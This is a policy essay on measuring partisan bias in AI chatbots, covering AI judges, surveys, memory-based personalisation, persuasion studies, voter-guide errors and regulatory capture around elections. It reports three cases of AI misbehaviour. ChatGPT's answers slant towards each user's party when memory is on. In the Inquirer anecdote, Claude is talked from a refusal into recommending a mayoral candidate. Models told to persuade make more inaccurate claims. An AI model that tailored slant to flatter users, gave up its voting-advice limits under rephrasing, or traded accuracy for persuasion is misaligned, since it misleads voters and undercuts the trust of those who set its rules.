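OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias, while Anthropic reports refusals separately. Academic researchers have also graded a pair of requests as even if the model declines both. A chatbot that refused every question about candidates would be neutral by that standard and biased by OpenAI's. A duty of balance would need OpenAI's approach, but a regulator would then have to decide which refusals are justified. A company that believes AI should stay out of elections would say that all its refusals to discuss candidates are justified.

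### AI models as judges

Both companies use their own models to grade their own models. Claude does not seem to favour itself crudely, since it gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher marks than it gave itself. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade some of the pairs, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The models may agree more often because they learned the same blind spots from similar text.

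The graders' verdicts differed most on Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was better argued. Claude marked both kinds as failing. Claude's standard seems closer to what a campaign would call fair, but a capable grader could still apply Anthropic's definition of even-handedness differently.

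The choice of judge can decide whether a company passes. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used three AI judges from different developers to grade the same pairs of political texts, written by 11 models. One judge found 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and another found 97.2%, so a company with these results could pass or fail a legal minimum of 90% depending on which of the two was used. The judges agreed on which topics the models handled worst. On gender, immigration and climate change, the researchers' chosen judge found between 60% and 75% of pairs even-handed, compared with 85.5% overall. Comparisons between topics may therefore be more reliable than absolute scores.

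AI judges can also be politically biased. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A judge that made these errors would mark down balanced answers for leaning left and overlook extreme rhetoric from the right.

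*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design, with a panel of three judge models from different families than the models under test. The judges answered only yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer praised a party's position or added charged language. The majority decided each question, and fixed rules turned the results into scores. A company and a regulator can therefore argue about the scoring rules without also disputing every judgment. Someone would still need to compare the panel's verdicts with those of human readers from both parties.

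### What readers perceive

The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used people instead of AI models as judges. Its 10,007 respondents compared pairs of answers on 30 political topics, making 180,126 judgments in total. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning. Even Democrats saw a leftward slant in the models of seven of the eight companies. Respondents perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

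xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived slant to the left, although Grok 4 later scored 96% on Anthropic's test. The survey came before Grok 4, so xAI may have changed the model's politics in between. But both results could also be true of the same model. Many of Anthropic's prompts ask a model to argue a particular side, whereas Westwood and his colleagues asked open questions, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model could argue both sides equally well on request and still lean one way when nobody tells it which side to take.

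When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant and thought the answers were better, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", which suggests that a company could seem more neutral partly by making its answers vaguer. Regular testing would also be difficult. Hall told Harrison that surveys on this scale cost too much to repeat often, and that AI could not yet predict people's perceptions accurately.

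### Different answers for different users

Most tests put questions to a model that has no information about the person asking, but a voter's own account may hold months of conversation about work, family and politics. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study of such accounts by Princeton researchers in the last four days before the midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

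A browser extension used each participant's ChatGPT account to ask about candidates' positions, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Repeating the question under each setting showed how much the answers varied by chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

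Switching memory on moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings were spread. Answers with and without memory also differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, equivalent to one answer in ten moving by one point. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources barely changed.

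Some answers changed much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the day before the election that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. Both findings can be true because the Princeton audit covered only ChatGPT and a short list of questions.

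The Princeton results are preliminary, and the researchers expect the numbers to change as they refine their analysis. The evidence that answers move towards the user's party is also statistically weaker than the evidence that memory changes the slant at all. But the design is strong, because most of the judge's error should cancel out. If it rates every answer as slightly more left-wing than it is, it will do so with memory on and off. The audit also gives a mild but real example of how balance across many answers can hide a slant in what each user sees.

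Users reveal their politics through their wording too. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked the same question with different loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants". Changing the term reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative also shifted its answers in that direction. A single bias score therefore describes how a model responds to one tester's wording, which may differ from the wording voters use.

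The language of the question also matters. Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write a case for, a case against and a neutral text on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral text fell between the other two. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. Some of this may come from the translations they used, but a test in English alone could easily miss bias in what a Spanish-speaking voter in Texas reads. Differently worded requests on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of the total variation, so a screenshot of one slanted answer is very weak evidence that a model is biased.

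### Do comparisons of candidates favour incumbents?

The companies organise their bias tests by topic, but voters choose between people. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that choice in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*. Before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, they had automated users put neutral questions to four search engines and two chatbots, then counted the parties, politicians and issues that the results mentioned.

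Damião and colleagues found that in Europe, ChatGPT and all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political group. In the United States, the search engines mentioned the two parties about equally, but 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Leaving out the economy reduced this to 62%. Westwood and his colleagues had found a slant to the left. Both findings can be true, because a search engine can mention one party's favourite issues while a chatbot's opinions sound like the other party's. Still, either party could pick the study that supports its complaint. Damião and colleagues had only 205 chatbot answers, so their findings are firmer for search engines.

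Their hardest problem was deciding what a fair number of mentions would be. They considered equal shares for every party, and shares based on past results, polls or press coverage. When an incumbent is running, the choice of baseline may largely determine whether a chatbot is judged biased. A sitting senator won the last election and has been in the news for six years, so a baseline of past votes or coverage would give her more space than her challenger. Equal space would help the challenger, but the chatbot might have little to draw on except his own website.

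None of these studies directly tests whether chatbots favour incumbents, and the answer isn't obvious. A chatbot will find more about a senator than about an unknown challenger, but what it finds will include her unpopular votes, while the challenger's website contains only promises. Peters and colleagues replaced party names with labels such as "Party A" to see whether a model was responding to the evidence or to what it already associated with the party. Researchers could test for a preference for incumbents in a similar way, by giving a model two candidates' records and swapping which candidate they label the incumbent. To find out whether the amount of online material matters, they would have to repeat the comparison with live web search across many races.

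Any such test should report results for each candidate as well as an average. Peters and colleagues tested three models on parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Overall scores for Germany ranged from 86.6% to 91.8%, but failures varied by party and became more common when the evidence was missing, vague or contradictory, as it often is for little-known candidates.

### When perception, symmetry and accuracy conflict

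Suppose two candidates for governor disagree about crime. One says it has doubled in four years, the other says it has fallen, and the state's figures show a fall of 10%. If a voter asks a chatbot who is right, an accurate answer sides with the second candidate. Making an equally strong case for both claims would be symmetrical but would leave the voter misinformed. The first candidate's supporters may well see the accurate answer as biased, and if there are many of them, a survey of perceived slant will show a problem that better wording can't fix. Hall acknowledged this conflict to Harrison, who reports that Hall thinks some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

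In the German and Dutch tests, models often showed a subtler form of bias by softening the language of the parties whose positions they summarised. This misinforms voters about a party, even though the milder summary may seem more neutral, and it probably helps parties with the harshest rhetoric most. Peters and colleagues therefore counted softening as a failure of impartiality.

A regulator could reduce these conflicts by putting accuracy first on factual questions and symmetry first on disputes about values, such as the death penalty. It could also survey readers to measure the appearance of bias, which is worth knowing even when the answers are fair. But the parties would fight over whether to treat subjects such as postal voting as questions of fact or of values.

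Existing tests on questions of value are good enough to justify publishing scores and investigating a model that performs as badly as Llama 4 did, but they are too imprecise to justify a fine that depends on the difference between 94% and 97%. Using a different grader can change a score by more than three percentage points.

### Measuring enforcement

A campaign that loses its account instead wants to know whether the company enforces its usage policy equally against both parties. Hardly anyone has measured this. Anthropic's 600-prompt election test comes closest. In the September version, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, without a system prompt, declined 99.67% of the harmful requests and none of the legitimate ones.

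That is a very good result for compliance with the election rules, but it doesn't show equal treatment because Anthropic gives no breakdown by party. Even with zero refusals in 300 legitimate requests, the true refusal rate could be about 1%. If half the requests had come from each party, the true rate for either could be about 2%. The test also covers only the model, while classifiers and human investigators play a large part in deciding who loses access.

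How much data would a proper test need? Suppose a company wrongly blocks 2% of one party's legitimate requests and 3% of the other's. The second party then suffers half as many wrongful blocks again as the first. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). The number of legitimate requests needed from each party is then:

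n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% standards. The middle part is the random variation to expect at those two rates. The last part is the gap between them, squared, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases. The same formula gives these figures for other rates:

| Wrongful blocks, one party | Wrongful blocks, the other | Legitimate requests needed from each |
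|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 370 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

The formula assumes that every request is independent, which is unrealistic. A classifier that blocks a request based on one consultant's template may also block requests from every other campaign that uses that template. If each campaign sends 50 requests, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between requests from the same campaign, the sample needed to compare rates of 2% and 3% rises almost sixfold, to about 22,500 requests per side.

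A large AI company might have that many requests, but comparing whole campaigns is harder. About 470 seats in Congress were on the ballot in 2026, so each party had at most about 470 nominees. Even if all of them used the same AI system, a comparison could reliably distinguish a wrongful suspension rate of 2% for one party from a rate of about 5.5% for the other, but not from a rate of 3%.

Confirmed violations are even rarer, with only five in Anthropic's sample of 250,000 conversations. If all five had come from one party's supporters, the difference would still not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because two equally large groups treated equally would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. At that rate, collecting 3,800 violations from each party's supporters would take 380 million conversations. Even a sample that large would not establish why the two groups'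 rates differed, as the dispute over Gmail's spam filter showed.

Reviewers could get around the shortage of cases by writing a few thousand legitimate campaign requests and submitting each one twice, changing only the party and the candidate's name. Any difference between the two responses would be due to that change or to chance, so the test would need fewer requests than a comparison of unrelated ones. The company would have to cooperate, since thousands of near-identical political requests could look like an influence operation. This method would test the model and the classifiers well, but not an investigator's decision to suspend a real campaign.

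### What a company would have to release

To let outsiders check how it treats real campaigns, a company would have to give them:

- *The totals.* These are the numbers of campaign accounts and election-related requests from each party, including those on which the company took no action. Without them, nobody can tell whether one party's share of the suspensions is too high.
- *Actions at every stage.* The company would record refusals by the model, flags by classifiers, warnings and suspensions separately, with the date and the rule involved. Otherwise a fair final decision could hide a biased classifier that cost one party's campaigns several days.
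- *A random sample of requests.* Reviewers would need both blocked and unblocked requests, with party names removed, to judge which blocks were wrong. Successful appeals are a poor substitute, because many campaigns never appeal.
- *A code for each campaign and vendor.* The code would conceal their names but show when hundreds of blocks came from a single template.
- *Dates of changes* to the model, the classifiers and the system prompt, so that reviewers don't mistake an update for a change in a party's behaviour.
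- *Access to the product that voters use,* with its system prompt, web search and memory, for testing the model's answers.

The company could give most of this to reviewers in confidence and publish only the totals and margins of error. It can identify the party of a registered campaign committee from public records. It should not try to infer the party of ordinary users, because a database of guesses about millions of people's politics would be more dangerous than the bias it was meant to detect. Researchers can instead do what the Princeton team did and ask volunteers to state their party, without passing the answers to the company.

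## How much influence over voters is at stake?

A fine or a compulsory audit is easier to justify if a biased chatbot could decide a Senate seat than if it could shift a few dozen votes. The size of this influence also affects how precise the tests of bias need to be. The tests can't distinguish a score of 94% from one of 97%, but this is a serious weakness only if a gap of that size could change an election result.

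AI could affect an election in three ways. A chatbot's answers may persuade voters, they may misinform voters about the rules and the candidates, or one campaign may get more out of AI tools than its rival. Evidence about chatbots' answers does little to justify usage policies that restrict campaigns.

### How many people ask

Estimates of how many US adults use AI for election information run from 8% to 40%. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% were using chatbots for information related to that year's elections, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October 2026. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites an estimate that 40% of Americans had used AI to look up election information. That estimate comes from the National Conference on Citizenship,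 a non-profit that worked with the Carter Center.

The two questions differ in scope. Pew asked about chatbots and one election. In the other question, "artificial intelligence" could also cover the summaries that search engines put above their results, and "had used" could include earlier elections. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that six in ten adults read AI search summaries. Someone who searched for her polling place and read the summary could truthfully answer yes to the broader question and no to Pew's. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, which falls between the other two results.

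Pew's figure is the better guide for a slanted conversation with ChatGPT or Claude, though it is imperfect. It may be too high because it covers adults, many of whom don't vote, and because use was higher among adults under 50 (11%) than among older adults (4%), who are more likely to vote. It may also be too low, since Pew finished its survey two weeks before Election Day, when the share of Claude conversations about elections was about ten times its September level.

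### What they ask for

Most people who use AI chatbots for election information want facts. Among such users in a Pew survey, 76% had looked for candidates' positions and 71% had checked a claim they had heard elsewhere, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. Forty per cent wanted suggestions for choosing a candidate, and the same share wanted help with registration, polling places or postal voting. This group had only 427 respondents, so each figure could be off by almost six points.

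*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which covers April and May 2026, gives a similar picture. Nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation and more than a fifth an analysis or summary, while only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Elections did increase demand for political conversations. In eight states with May primaries, politics' share of conversations rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later.

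Pew's 40% and Claude's 3% are compatible because Pew counted people who had asked for suggestions at least once, while the Claude analysis counted conversations, including many that had nothing to do with an election. Claude may also decline at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* describes a Los Angeles Democrat who photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to vote. Claude declined, but after she asked for progressive groups' views and strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. Neither count measures how much such an answer matters to the person who gets it.

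### What the persuasion experiments found

Chatbots seem to persuade people through facts, or claims that look like facts, so they may influence voters even though voters ask them for facts and not opinions.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. About 2,300 Americans took part some two months before the 2024 presidential election. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of preference. The model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times what researchers had measured for conventional campaign advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, models moved the other side's voters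 by around ten points.

The models in these experiments relied mainly on evidence and polite argument, and they became less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Some of their claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. A company that blocks false statements may therefore block more from one side even if it applies the rule evenly.

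In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI models persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive instruction was to pack in information, but it reduced accuracy. With GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

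Both teams told the models to persuade, whereas a model accused of partisan bias is usually supposed to be neutral. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) came closer to that situation by having 935 registered US voters discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with three chatbots that had no instruction to favour either man. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That is a large change, but the study compared answers before and after the conversation, and some people might have changed their minds just by thinking about the policies without a chatbot.

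Direct recommendations can also be lopsided. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, and had it recommend a party to each. They compared its recommendations with those of a standard formula that matches voters to parties by their distance on each issue, weighted by how much the voter cares about it. The recommendations matched for just under 70% of voters. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

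For a slim majority of the voters, Gemini's choice was still closer to their stated views than the party they had voted for, and the gain was larger among people with little interest in politics. No voter received this advice, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would follow it. It does suggest that a rule against all recommendations, like Brazil's, would block some good advice along with the bad.

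### From a paid experiment to a real vote

Participants in an experiment are paid to read what the model writes closely, often with no rival source in front of them, and they report their opinions minutes later. A real voter can close the window, and she will also see advertisements and hear from relatives and the candidates before she votes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later, which is impressive for a single conversation, but more than half had faded.

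A shift of a few points on a preference scale is also not the same as a shift of a few per cent of votes, because only people near the middle change sides. Someone whose warmth towards Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 still votes for Trump.

Earlier campaign research is a reason for caution. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing and mail. Their best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Campaigns did seem to persuade people when they made contact early and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it had usually faded by Election Day. In the American part of their study, Lin and colleagues also contacted people early and measured the effect immediately.

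Some differences point in the opposite direction. A voter who chooses to ask a question probably cares about the answer, and she may trust a chatbot that has helped her with other things for a year. She may ask several times. She may also be voting in a primary or a judicial race, where party labels offer little help and she has no firm opinion to overcome. Lin and colleagues found large effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, which most people had presumably thought about less than they had about Trump.

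Evidence from the 2026 midterms could eventually settle some of this. So far, published work covers how people used chatbots and what answers they got. Princeton's audit, for instance, found that ChatGPT's answers shifted slightly towards each user's own party, but it did not measure votes. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many votes chatbots changed.

### Errors in voter guides

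The evidence that chatbots make mistakes is much better. In October 2026 the Washington Post had six of them write more than 3,000 voter guides, covering addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan report that 48% of the guides didn't name the address's congressional district and 22% of the rest named the wrong one, so about 11% of all the guides gave the voter the wrong House race. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri. Claude listed candidates for two Wyoming state offices as US Senate candidates.

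Other tests produced very different error rates:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Questions about elections, four chatbots | Nearly 36% of answers had a factual error |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Voting rules and logistics, seven AI products | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate; 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Kevin Greene, Princeton, 2026 | Time, place, manner and eligibility | Most answers accurate 92–95% of the time |

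The first result comes from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the second from Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), and the third from Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026). Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. It is easier to look up when the polls close than to find everything on the ballot for a particular address, and a minor mistake about a candidate's career may count as an error in one test and never come up in another.

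Error rates also varied by chatbot. In Gardner's study, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings after NPR covered them, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

A voter given the wrong list of candidates will often see the right one on her ballot, but by then it may be too late to register if she was also given the wrong deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, and a voter who relied on them could have lost her vote.

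Even so, errors favour one party only if they fall more heavily on the other party's supporters. None of these tests shows that they do, but the language gap could plausibly have that effect. In Gardner's study, 32% of Spanish-language voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Greene also found lower accuracy in Spanish. In a state where Spanish speakers lean towards one party, these errors hurt that party more, even if nobody intended it. Better data and testing in more languages would address the problem without requiring anyone to judge political balance.

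### Campaigns' unequal use of the tools

The evidence is weakest for the route that usage policies control. Republicans used AI video far more than Democrats did in 2026, and consultants in general have adopted AI quickly, but nobody appears to have shown that better access to a chatbot won a campaign more votes.

If personal tailoring adds less than a point, six versions of a fundraising email may persuade hardly anyone more than one good version would, though they could still save staff time or raise more money. Conversation looks more powerful than tailoring, since Hackenburg and colleagues found it roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than a fixed message. This suggests that unequal access to voter-facing chatbots, which OpenAI forbids and Anthropic allows, would be a bigger concern than unequal access to drafting tools. But a campaign's chatbot still has to attract undecided voters, and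 most people who seek out a candidate's chatbot may already support her.

Campaigns can also try to influence what general-purpose chatbots say, but they can't easily dictate the answers through their own websites, which supplied only 4.6% of the citations in Gardner's study. Local and regional news supplied 17%. When the researchers asked about attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while partisan outlets rose, but only to 8.3%. Small websites can still introduce errors. For an address in Georgia, ChatGPT repeated a mistake from a site whose owner told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." An organised group could presumably spread false information this way on purpose.

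### A rough count of votes

How many votes could a slightly slanted chatbot move? Take a Senate race in which 2 million people vote, and assume that:

- 8% of voters use a chatbot for election information, as in Pew's survey of adults
- 76% of those users ask about candidates' positions, and all of them get answers with a mild slant towards the same candidate
- one in 200 of the people who see the slant switches from the other candidate as a result

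The last figure is a guess. It is deliberately low, because a mild slant should persuade less than a model that sets out to persuade. The number of switched votes is then:

2,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.76 × 0.005 ≈ 610

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by twice that, about 1,200 votes or 0.06 percentage points. Changing the assumptions gives very different answers:

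| Assumption changed | Change in margin (votes) | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 0.06 |
| 40% of voters use AI for election information | 6,100 | 0.30 |
| One in 1,000 switches | 240 | 0.01 |
| One in 50 switches | 4,900 | 0.24 |
| 40% use AI and one in 50 switches | 24,300 | 1.2 |
| Only a chatbot with two thirds of users is slanted | 810 | 0.04 |
| Only a chatbot with 3% of users is slanted | 36 | 0.002 |
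| 60% of those who see a slant see it towards one candidate, 40% towards the other | 240 | 0.01 |

The 40% row probably overstates the influence, since it counts a glance at a search summary the same as a conversation. The last row matters because of Princeton's finding. A chatbot that leans towards each user's own party mostly tells people what they already think, and any switching it causes will largely cancel out unless one party's supporters use it much more.

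Under the unchanged assumptions, a shift of 0.06 points could change the winner in only a very small number of Senate races. Al Franken won Minnesota's 2008 race by 312 votes out of about 2.9 million, and the shift there would have been about 1,800 votes, more than his margin. Rick Scott won Florida's 2018 race by about 10,000 votes out of 8.2 million, and a shift of about 5,000 votes would not have changed the winner.

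The estimated effect of errors about voting procedure is even smaller. If 40% of the chatbot users in the same state ask how to vote, and 5.9% of them get an answer that could mislead them, that is about 3,800 people. If one in twenty of those people loses their vote as a result, about 190 votes are lost. If those votes would have split 55–45 between the parties, the margin changes by 19 votes, so the harm to the 190 people is a better reason to fix the errors than the effect on the margin.

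The margin grows in proportion to a chatbot's share of users. A slant that moves 36 votes in a small chatbot moves 810 in one the size of ChatGPT. A legal duty that applied only above a certain number of users would therefore cover most of the risk and spare small developers the cost.

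## Who would capture the overseer?

Even a duty that applied only to the largest chatbots would need somebody to enforce it, and that overseer would gain some power over what millions of voters read. Anyone who wanted to influence those voters could try to steer the overseer, which is easier than persuading a whole state. The most likely to try are the AI companies, the party in power, and organised groups that keep complaining until the overseer favours their side.

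### How capture works

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation because it can keep out competitors or hold up prices, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. The public loses, but each person loses too little to notice. If a rule gained one AI company $50 million at the expense of 150 million voters, it would cost each voter about 33 cents, which is too little to justify hiring a lobbyist.

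Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from them. States with better roads also tended to set higher limits, as one would expect if legislatures were acting in the public interest.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained why private information makes capture possible. Lawmakers in their model rely on an agency to find out something that a firm knows and they don't, such as its true costs. An official who finds the proof can report it or keep quiet. If a report would cost the firm an amount R, the firm will spend up to R on silence. Favours such as a future job are a wasteful way to pay, so each dollar of benefit to the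 official costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ is the waste. The most the official can gain by keeping quiet is then:

R ÷ (1 + λ)

Suppose an AI company would lose $6 million if a reviewer reported that its classifier wrongly blocked one party's campaigns, and that favours cost the company twice what they are worth to the reviewer (λ = 1). The company could then offer the reviewer favours worth up to $3 million to stay silent. Lawmakers can reward honest reports by at least that much, or they can reduce the company's potential loss (R). Laffont and Tirole concluded that the threat of capture is a reason to reduce R. Publishing the underlying data also helps, because a reviewer's silence can't hide errors that everyone can see.

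The official in this model can hide evidence but can't invent it. A reviewer of political bias has more freedom because AI judges disagree about the same answers, so a captured reviewer could pick the judge that gives the convenient result.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought people diagnosed capture too easily. A decision that pleases an industry may also be correct. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore state what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the interest group wanted. The accuser should also show that the group intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak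 capture, which reduces the benefit of regulation but doesn't eliminate it.

### The companies' election money

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two networks, each with one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

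| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and a national AI rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors include | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic gave millions to a linked non-profit |
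| Spending on Alex Bores in New York | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI, was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from official filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so although Leading the Future defeated Bores, it did not clearly defeat his policy.

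The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's biggest bet on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already concluded in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

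Stigler's theory that concentrated interests win when the public isn't paying attention may explain the failure, because in 2026 the public was paying attention. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But few voters will ever follow an argument about how to audit a classifier, so a company would have the best chance of getting its way on that kind of question.

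The rest of the money may not have been wasted either. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where money is unlikely to change who wins but is a sensible way to befriend people who will soon vote on AI laws. It also aimed to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). A state legislator who watched $8.1 million go into defeating Bores may hesitate to sponsor a similar bill, though nobody has shown that this has happened. Some of the money is hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

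A political donor that also sets campaign rules has a conflict of interest. During the primary, OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging applied to Bores's campaign while OpenAI's president was helping fund the network that opposed him. If his staff had asked ChatGPT for a mass email about AI regulation that named no candidate, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the email was "implied" advocacy. Anthropic would have had the same problem with Lasher, whose main rival was backed by a network that Anthropic's chief executive funds.

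No evidence has emerged that either company treated a campaign differently because of this money. But judges step aside from cases in which they have a stake even without proof that they would rule corruptly, partly because such proof is so hard to get. A campaign suspended by one of these companies would be unable to rule out that the money had influenced the decision. Brockman and Amodei gave their own money, which is not quite the same as a corporate donation. Anthropic stipulated that its gift to the non-profit could not be spent on elections, which helps, but the gift could still free up other money for that purpose.

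The conflict also crosses party lines. Bores and Lasher are both Democrats, and both networks court both parties. A review board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats could still consist entirely of people whose parties had taken money from the same AI investors. Its members would have to disclose such ties and step aside from cases involving those ties.

### What presidents did with the fairness doctrine

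Presidents have used broadcasting rules for partisan ends since before the fairness doctrine existed. Samples and Matzko write that Franklin Roosevelt, whom most newspapers opposed, pushed the FCC in 1941 to investigate newspapers that owned radio stations. The FCC's chairman, James Fly, stopped issuing the more powerful FM licences to newspapers during the hearings and continued the freeze afterwards. Privately, he wanted to avoid any appearance of "punitive political considerations towards the press".

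John F. Kennedy's administration went further. In 1963, while right-wing radio hosts were attacking his nuclear test ban treaty, Kennedy appointed a new FCC chairman and, as Samples and Matzko recount, stressed to him that stations should "be kept fair." Two months later the FCC signalled that it would consider listeners' fairness complaints when renewing licences. Meanwhile, the White House secretly organised a citizens' committee that demanded airtime from stations critical of the treaty. When a station in Cullman, Alabama, offered to sell the committee airtime, the FCC ruled that stations had to provide it free to anyone who said they couldn't pay. In the last weeks of the 1964 campaign, Democrats used the threat of complaints to get about 1,700 free broadcasts for Lyndon Johnson.

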